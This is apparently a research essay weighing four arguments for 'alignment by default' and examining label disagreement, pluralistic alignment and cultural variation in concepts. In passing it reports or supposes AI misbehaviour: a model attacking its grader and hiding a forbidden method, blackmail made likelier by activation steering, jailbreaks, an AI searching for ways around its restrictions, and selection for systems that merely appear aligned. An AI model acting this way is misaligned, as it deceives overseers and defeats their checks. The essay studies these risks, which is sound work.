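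*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary conversations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on the model's first answers and left unchanged as the user replied gave results that moved with the answer the model kept. The historical experiments provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Models were more likely to defend a falsehood that people of the era believed when its truth score was higher. The probability rose from about 7% for scores one standard deviation below average to 27% for scores one standard deviation above.

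This explanation fits the political probes well. Their scores changed on the controversial statements where the persona's answers changed, and often stayed the same where the model refused to follow the persona, as on climate change. The explanation fits the historical probes less well. A model playing Darwin would be expected to assert that the aether exists, but the statement's truth score hardly rose. The explanation would fit better if the model predicted that its Darwin would back down when challenged, as the persona usually did.

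Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in the probe's training to try to rule out that it was tracking the expected answer, and its ratings still reversed during conversations. But those examples covered only one artificial reason for giving a different answer, so the probe could still have been tracking the answer that fits a character. They also recorded activations after the answer had appeared, so they couldn't test whether those activations cause the model to choose it.

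Researchers could combine opposite day with a political persona by telling a model to play a conservative who must say the opposite of what he thinks. They would then apply a truth probe to controversial claims. If the probe's results matched the conservative's real views, the persona would have changed how the model represents those claims. If they matched his reversed answers, the probe would be tracking what the model is about to say.

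## Which picture arguments for alignment by default need

People argue for alignment by default in at least four ways, and the arguments need different things from a model's conceptual schemes.

| Argument | Claim | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | A good predictor already represents human values, so modest training data can point to them | A target that the data can single out |
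| Inheritance | A model trained on human text takes on human norms | A decent default that stays put |
| Interpretation | A capable model grasps what its user means | Switching to that user's concepts |
| Minimal | A catastrophe is bad on every human scheme | Overlap between schemes |

Easy switching would help the interpretation argument and damage the inheritance argument, while the minimal argument might survive on either picture.

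### Pointing to values

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argues that any sufficiently good predictor of people must contain human values somewhere, so the hard part is pointing to them. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values. But nobody could use the simulation to promote those values without first finding them among the molecules.

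Neural networks trained only to predict often represent some concepts, such as "tree", with a single neuron or direction in their activations. Wentworth suggests that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarizes everything about an object that matters to things far away. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference a mile away, because noise wipes out their influence. A predictor with limited capacity uses less of it by keeping the summary and dropping the details, so many different predictors should end up with roughly the same concept.

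In 2020, he argued that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of people should include their values. He gave a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple way. If they did, he gave only a 10% to 20% chance that training on human feedback would make a system use this representation. He therefore put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term.

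He has since clarified that he thinks the things people value are natural abstractions, but that he is agnostic about whether values themselves are. The difference matters for questions such as what counts as a fair share. Nearly everyone has concepts of work done, need and equal shares, and a model could learn all three by predicting text. But people weigh them differently, and natural abstractions don't determine the right weights, so further training data would have to supply those.

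Wentworth had doubts about feedback because any data about what people want measures it imperfectly. The data must be good enough for a system to do well by using its representation of human values, but too poor for the system to work out how developers collected it. Otherwise the system could do even better by predicting the ratings, errors included. He thought there might be no data that meets both conditions. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a similar danger for a hypothetical brain-like AI. If its motivations fit the reward too closely, it might kidnap people and force them to give positive feedback.

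### How few labels it takes

Suppose two groups' concepts of harm agree on 90% of cases, and a model has learned both. Developers want it to use the first group's concept, so they ask members of that group to label randomly chosen cases as harmful or harmless. The labels can't distinguish the two concepts until one of them covers a disputed case. If the groups dispute a share *d* of cases, the chance that *n* labels include no disputed case is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

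| Number of labels | Chance of no disputed case (10% disputed) | Chance of no disputed case (1% disputed) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 300 | practically zero | 5% |

If 10% of cases are in dispute, 50 labels will almost certainly identify the first group's concept, and will usually do so even if the labellers sometimes make mistakes. If 5% of labels are wrong, each label on a disputed case favours one concept over the other by 19 to one (95% against 5%). Fifty labels should include about five disputed cases. If four of those labels are right and one is wrong, the odds are still 19<sup>3</sup>, or nearly 7,000 to one, in favour of the right concept.

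The right-hand column shows what happens if developers mostly pick easy cases. They might do this unintentionally, for example by discarding every case on which labellers disagree. The labels would then contain almost no information about whose concept the model should use, so the model would use whatever default it already had.

Now suppose that half the labellers come from each group, and the data don't record who labelled what. Half the labels on disputed cases will be "harmful", so a perfect predictor will give that label a probability of 50%. Every labeller had a definite view of these cases, so the model has learned a scheme that none of them holds.

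Mixed labels also close Wentworth's window quickly. A hundred labels should include about ten disputed cases. If the labels on those cases split evenly, and labellers make mistakes 5% of the time, the data favour "whatever a random labeller would say" over either group's concept by about 4,000 to one. Only a very strong initial preference for one group's concept would outweigh that evidence. Otherwise, the model would learn a fact about how developers collected the data, which Wentworth hoped to avoid.

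An uneven mix of labellers can produce a real group's concept. If 60% of labellers belong to the first group and developers train the model to maximize ratings, its verdicts will match that group's nearly every time. But this depends on there being only two groups. If three equal groups disagree about only three cases, and each group is outvoted on a different one, the majority's verdicts differ from every group's concept on one case, so the model again learns a scheme that nobody holds.

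Raters often disagree, so real ratings are closer to the mixed labels. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that common training methods aim at the average human preference and so treat real differences between people as noise. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the term "value monism" for the assumption that a single reward model can capture one universal set of preferences.

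The pointing argument therefore works best if the model has learned several distinct concepts and the labels consistently favour one of them, so it doesn't need an averaged scheme. There is reasonable evidence that small amounts of data can select a character or viewpoint. For example, training on archaic bird names brought out nineteenth-century beliefs. But developers would still have to choose whose labels to use, and ordinary training on ratings from a mixed pool is a poor way to make that choice.

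### Norms inherited from human text

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) makes the inheritance argument that a model can't master the meanings of words without also learning norms, because meaning depends on how people use language. To continue a moral discussion convincingly, a model has to represent something about how such discussions work, such as that a promise binds the speaker, or that an excuse accepts a standard but claims an exception to it. On this view, predicting text gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. Post-training selects from this prior, so it doesn't have to create values from nothing.

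As evidence, the essay cites a comparison of base models with their post-trained versions on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. The base models predicted human behaviour better, by nearly ten to one, in games with several rounds, where people reward and punish each other's earlier moves. The post-trained models did better in single-round games. This suggests that base models pick up a wide range of human behaviour, but they could do so without favouring its better parts, since people retaliate as well as cooperate.

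The essay accepts this, saying that models "inherit all of us", not just the best. It discusses tests in which Anthropic's Mythos model attacked a program that was grading its work, and others in which it sometimes used a forbidden method, then solved the problem again with a permitted one to hide this. The essay interprets these as the failings of people under pressure, not signs of an alien goal, so better supervision and incentives should reduce them. It also cites Anthropic's finding that strengthening a direction for "desperate" in another model's activations made blackmail more likely. If that is right, the model inherited the bad behaviour in the same way as the good.

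A model that has inherited everybody's norms is safe only if it reliably uses the decent ones. In a 2026 online discussion, Andreoletti divides alignment by default into two predictions. The first is that developers can easily train an aligned persona. The second is that this persona will dominate, and perhaps be the only one the model expresses, even when users try to bring out another. Andreoletti thinks jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second prediction and weaker evidence against the first. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) makes a similar case against optimists who point to current models' good moral reasoning.

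The Cosmos Institute's essay treats deliberate misuse as a serious but separate problem. This separation is fair when an attacker has worked hard to find a prompt, since a decent person can also be tricked. It is less convincing for cues that nobody intended as attacks. The opening of an article about a music genre changed the values ChatGPT expressed, and a long conversation about chakras led a model to give wrong answers on that topic. Models clearly have defaults, because their answers lean toward Western values when the prompt names no country, but ordinary use can shift them.

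The essay also describes two findings that would count against its view: that post-training aligns a system trained without human data as easily as it aligns a language model, and that a prompt's framing does not affect how human-like a base model's behaviour is. The second test is awkward for the inheritance argument because sensitivity to framing also makes a default unstable. If one prompt can easily bring out human norms in a model, another may just as easily bring out somebody else's.

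Developers can influence the default before post-training begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding positive text about AI systems at an intermediate stage of training made models more aligned. The effect persisted after post-training on more than four million assistant examples. This supports the claim that early training can leave lasting tendencies. It also suggests that the default depends on which texts developers include, so a good default may require deliberate choices. A participant in the discussion *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* similarly reports that training a model on a character and on reflections about its own behaviour can make it more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

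Later training could still move the default. A post that Westover and Khandelwal helped write for the blog of AI safety organization Redwood Research discusses the idea that developers can apply only a limited amount of selection pressure. If they select too hard against bad results on particular tests, models may drift in ways that those tests miss. *I'm Bearish on Personas for ASI Safety* (2026) questions whether a human-like persona would keep human values while developers trained it into a superintelligence. A commenter replies that people would face much the same problem if they made themselves vastly more intelligent, because they have no kind, superintelligent people to imitate either. The reply suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to language models, but that wouldn't make the default any more stable.

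Even a stable default may be decent only by some people's standards. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual target of alignment as a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. This may not matter in cases that everybody agrees about, but the inheritance argument gives no reason to expect that a model will express its user's norms in disputed ones.

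### Grasping what the user means

Older stories about dangerous AI often feature a machine that follows instructions literally, like a genie granting a badly worded wish. The interpretation argument is that language models are unlikely to fail this way, because working out what people mean is a large part of predicting what they write. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the related point that current models must understand concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early in their development (*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, 2025). He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic.

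Understanding an instruction can require more than a typical concept of harm. Suppose a forum moderator who belongs to one of the two groups in the labelling example asks a model to delete harmful comments. If the groups disagree about 10% of the forum's 1,000 comments, a model with the moderator's concept makes no mistakes, one that guesses at random on the disputed comments makes about 50, and one with the other group's concept makes 100.

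A caricature of a group's concept can be worse than either. Suppose the model follows the moderator's group on every disputed comment but exaggerates how unusual the group is, and so misjudges 15% of the 900 comments on which everybody agrees. It then makes 135 mistakes, more than if it had used the other group's concept. This argument therefore requires models to switch accurately, and the evidence that they do is weak. Models often exaggerate the differences between groups, and some gave answers further from those of French people when told to answer as a French person.

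Knowing the user's group would often not be enough anyway, because members of a group have different concepts. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, compared three ways to describe a person to a model. Examples of the person's own judgements were the most informative. A value profile, a short text describing values that could explain those judgements, was second and kept over 70% of the useful information in the examples. Demographic facts were the least informative. Groups based on similar value profiles also predicted people's judgements better than demographic groups did.

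So a model might do better to ask a user about a few comments than to guess from the user's nationality. If it knows which cases people disagree about, it can distinguish two concepts with one yes-or-no question. Six such questions could in principle distinguish 64 concepts, which is more than the 50 or so versions that some everyday concepts seem to have in the American population. The model would need to ask a few more because people don't always answer consistently.

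Getting a model to use people's answers is harder than collecting them. Sorensen distinguishes prompts that bring out something a model already knows from prompts that require it to set aside its usual answer and follow the information in the prompt. Current post-training makes models better at handling the first kind and at following instructions, but worse at the second kind, including adapting to a person's judgements. Sorensen's Spectrum Tuning trains a model on more than 40 data sources, many of them about how people's answers vary, and often improves on both base and post-trained models. This suggests that models switch poorly partly because of how developers train them, and that developers can correct this with extra work.

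A model may get a user's known judgements right through the wrong decision process. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied how well models follow the decision policies of different organizations. In one domain, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the intended policy. This difference could matter in cases that nobody considered when writing the policy. For the forum, a good test would be a kind of comment that appears in none of the moderator's examples.

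In line with the interpretation argument, models adapt to their users, often without instructions. For most requests, a rough grasp of what the user means is enough. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that a model adopts the user's concepts where people disagree.

### Avoiding what everyone calls a catastrophe

The minimal argument avoids this difficulty because it requires agreement only about the worst outcomes. Two people who disagree about whether a rude joke is harmful can still agree that killing everyone is. A model that averages their concepts of harm will also classify killing everyone as harmful, since both concepts clearly include it, and a model that switches between the concepts will do so whichever one it uses. Flattening does no damage here because there is hardly any dissent for it to remove.

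Carlsmith's essay gives a more detailed reason to think that rough agreement might be enough. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world that people consider worthless. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would create such a world. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely. Such a system needs to reject certain actions, such as seizing power, but its reasons need not be fully human.

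He compares this with image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture so that a classifier makes an error no person would make, which shows that it does not process pictures as people do. The classifier may still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Similarly, a model's concept of a catastrophe could differ from ours in odd cases and still rule out the actions that matter.

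An AI system may search for ways around its own restrictions, and broad overlap between concepts of harm protects less well against a system that searches hard than against one that rarely looks for harmful plans. If a system rejects 999 out of every 1,000 catastrophic plans, the chance that it accepts any single plan is 0.1%. If it considers 5,000 independent ones, the chance that it accepts at least one is 99.3% (1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>). Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, known as the nearest unblocked strategy, for systems that have long-term goals of their own.

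The claim that catastrophe is bad on every scheme also needs qualification. Training text includes villains, and a few real people who would welcome human extinction. A model that can switch to any character can switch to these, so the overlap has to hold among the schemes the model is likely to use. People may also disagree about whether less extreme outcomes are catastrophes. If AI systems gradually took over most important decisions and ran things well, some people would consider this a disaster and others an improvement.

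This argument depends the least of the four on whether models have one averaged scheme or many switchable ones. The experiments indirectly support the overlap it needs. For example, under both political personas, a model's contrast between kind and cruel stayed close to its contrast between good and bad, even as its judgements of contested actions changed. But the experiments tested ordinary judgements in short conversations, so they provide little evidence about what a powerful system would do when a catastrophic action served its goals.

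### Three kinds of pluralism

Disagreement is a problem for some of these arguments, but researchers can also make accommodating it part of the goal. Sorensen and colleagues define pluralistic alignment as alignment with people who have diverse values, and distinguish three forms.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

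The imaginary models that sorted the odd chair show how these forms differ. One group called it a chair 90% of the time and another group of equal size did so 30% of the time, which averages to 60%. The table includes the model that swapped the two groups' rates.

| Model | Steerable to each group | Matches the whole population | Matches each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
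| Blended | No | Yes | No |
| Collapsed | No | No | No |
| Caricaturing | Typical answers only | No | No |
| Swapped | No | Yes | No |

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use an example like the swapped model to show that a model can match a whole population perfectly and still make large errors about every group in it. Likewise, a model that swapped the two groups' concepts of harm would match the population as a whole but give each group the other's verdict on every disputed case.

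None of the models in the table is Overton-pluralistic, because each answers with a single verdict. But even a collapsed model could be Overton-pluralistic if it always answered that some people would call the object a chair and others wouldn't. Overton pluralism therefore doesn't require switching, or any variation in a model's answers. It may also be fairly easy to achieve. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that long chatbot answers already tend to include several perspectives, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training even a single small model to give such answers.

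The interpretation argument needs steerable pluralism, since the model has to use its user's concepts. Describing both views of a disputed comment doesn't settle whether to delete it. The pointing argument needs something similar during training, when labels take the place of the user's request. A good inherited default might be Overton-pluralistic, with the model explaining disagreements instead of imposing one group's answer.

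None of the four arguments needs distributional pluralism, though it suits a simulated survey. In the labelling example, the model that tossed a coin on disputed cases matched the population exactly but would be a poor moderator. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that a model matching a population would also repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

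Sorensen and colleagues also treat an answer as correct, not just reasonable, if the overwhelming majority of people from many backgrounds would agree with it. By that definition, it is correct to say that human extinction would be bad. An Overton-pluralistic model would not need to balance that answer with the opposite view, so pluralism is compatible with the minimal argument.

Researchers have tested these forms unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare with. Four tested whether a model covered the range of views in a whole population, but none did so for a country or a smaller group. We therefore have very little evidence on whether a model asked about Jordanian views, for instance, would describe the disagreements among Jordanians.

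### The objection from cultural variation

If people in different cultures form different concepts, a model trained on Chinese text and one trained on English text may do so too, and neither model's concepts would be more natural than the other's. People from different cultures also have minds far more alike than a human mind and an AI system are likely to be, so a concept that varies even among people is unlikely to be one that every good predictor would learn. This objection applies most directly to the pointing argument.

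One reply is that cultures can have different concepts because they have encountered different things. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would soon recognize it as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere snowy. On this weaker version of the theory, there is a limited stock of useful concepts, and each culture uses some of them. A model that learns from all cultures could then acquire most of them, which would give it switchable schemes.

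The human evidence fits this version fairly well. Chinese and English speakers largely agreed on which containers were similar, although they named them differently, and the two groups of Belgian students ranked activities in nearly the same order. But differences in what people have encountered can't easily explain the many versions of "finch" among Americans. Much of the variation seems to be in the details of a concept, which natural abstractions may not determine.

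The reply is less helpful for values. Two cultures can have the same concepts of honesty and loyalty but disagree about whether to lie for a friend. Wentworth has said he doubts that human values are a natural abstraction, mainly for reasons like the large differences between cultures. If he is right, then however well a model predicts, it would not have a single set of human values for training data to point to. Developers could still point to one group's values, or to a procedure for settling disagreements, but they would have to decide which.

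In the interpretation argument, cultural variation is something for the model to learn, so variation alone doesn't refute the argument. But rare groups leave little text for the model to learn from. Variation hardly affects the minimal argument, as long as the schemes still agree about catastrophes.

### Representing values and pursuing them

All four arguments face a further objection, which is that a model could represent human values accurately and still act on something else. The Cosmos Institute's essay compares such a model to an actor whose skill at playing both saints and villains doesn't make him a saint. The essay replies that a model which has learned the full range of human norms has absorbed the structure that makes post-training work. This explains why post-training has good material to select from, but it doesn't show that post-training selects the right part or that the model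 will act on that part when it matters.

Carlsmith offers a better reply. Natural selection could not make people care directly about inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well they spread their genes, including through relatives), because they had no such concept until recently. But a language model has concepts like honesty before post-training begins. Post-training can build motivations out of those concepts, so the model's motivations are more likely, though far from certain, to involve honesty as people understand it.

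He also thinks pessimists interpret the record unevenly. They count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, so they should count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. This is a fair point, but Wentworth identified a limit to it in 2020. If developers keep whichever systems seem to do what people want, they may select systems that are good at appearing to do so. Good behaviour is then weaker evidence of good motivation.

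In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith applies the distinction to cases that nobody has considered, where an AI system must decide how to extend a human concept. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of extending concepts as people would, and he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so. A model that can work out what Jordanians would count as an insult might still use another standard when it writes to a Jordanian.

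Experiments on models' internal representations give some evidence on both sides. Models that played Darwin seemed to represent what he would accept separately from what is true, so a model can represent a scheme without adopting it. Steering experiments show that some representations do affect answers. For example, changing a model's political values altered its choices in new dilemmas. But answering a dilemma doesn't require the model to give anything up, so this result doesn't test the objection, which is about what a system does when its values conflict with something else it has learned to seek.

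Researchers could test this with the forum. They would first check that a model classifies disputed comments as the moderator's group does, then train it on a separate task that rewards it for keeping the forum busy. If it still deleted the comments it classified as harmful, even when leaving them up would earn more reward, that would be evidence that the moderator's concept guides its actions. If it classified them as harmful but left them up, it would represent the group's concept without acting on it.
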